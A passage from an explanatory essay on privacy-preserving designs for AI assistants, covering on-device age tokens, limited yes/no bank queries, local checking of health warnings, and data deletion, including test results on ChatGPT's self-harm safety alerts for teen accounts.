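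A user's choice of settings can also be revealing, since someone who blocks gambling content may have had a gambling problem. But people also block it out of dislike or caution, so a setting reveals less than a diagnosis does.

For facts that need proof, the user's own device could hold the evidence and share only the conclusion. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* describes reusable age tokens. A person would verify their age on their phone, which would then send each service only the fact that they are, for example, over 18. From January 2027, a simpler California law will require operating systems to ask for a user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account, and to pass an age bracket to apps. This spares people from sending a passport to every company, but it relies on whoever sets up the device to tell the truth. Family computers would remain a problem, because a child can use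 one that an adult has set up.

Savings could work in a similar way. Before a trade, Ana's bank could tell the assistant only whether she has at least ten times the amount she is about to trade. If she doesn't, the assistant could warn her without ever seeing her balance. The bank would have to limit the number of questions, though, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possible balances. Ten well-chosen questions would narrow a range of $1 million to about $1,000.

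Health advice could stay even more private. Suppose a fasting plan is dangerous for people with any of twelve medical conditions. The assistant could send Ben's phone all twelve warnings, and a small program on the phone could check them against his health records and show only the one about insulin. The company would never learn that he has diabetes. This would work less well when his condition should change the whole plan, because the assistant would then need to know about it.

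When an assistant needs a fact about its user, the company can delete it at about the time it goes out of date. It could delete Ana's balance after the trade and Ben's grief at the end of the chat, unless he asked the assistant to remember it. Suicide risk is the hardest exception, because the signs may be spread over weeks. OpenAI uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize dangers that become clear only over time, and so far uses them only for the risk of self-harm or harm to others. Common Sense Media's tests suggest that such a system may depend heavily on stored history. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly on more than a dozen new teen accounts, some for up to an hour, and none triggered an alert to a parent. The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours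 before alerts work, but some of the accounts that triggered no alert had been linked for longer. A company that keeps these records to save lives should store them separately, set a date for deleting them, and keep them away from anyone who sells advertising.
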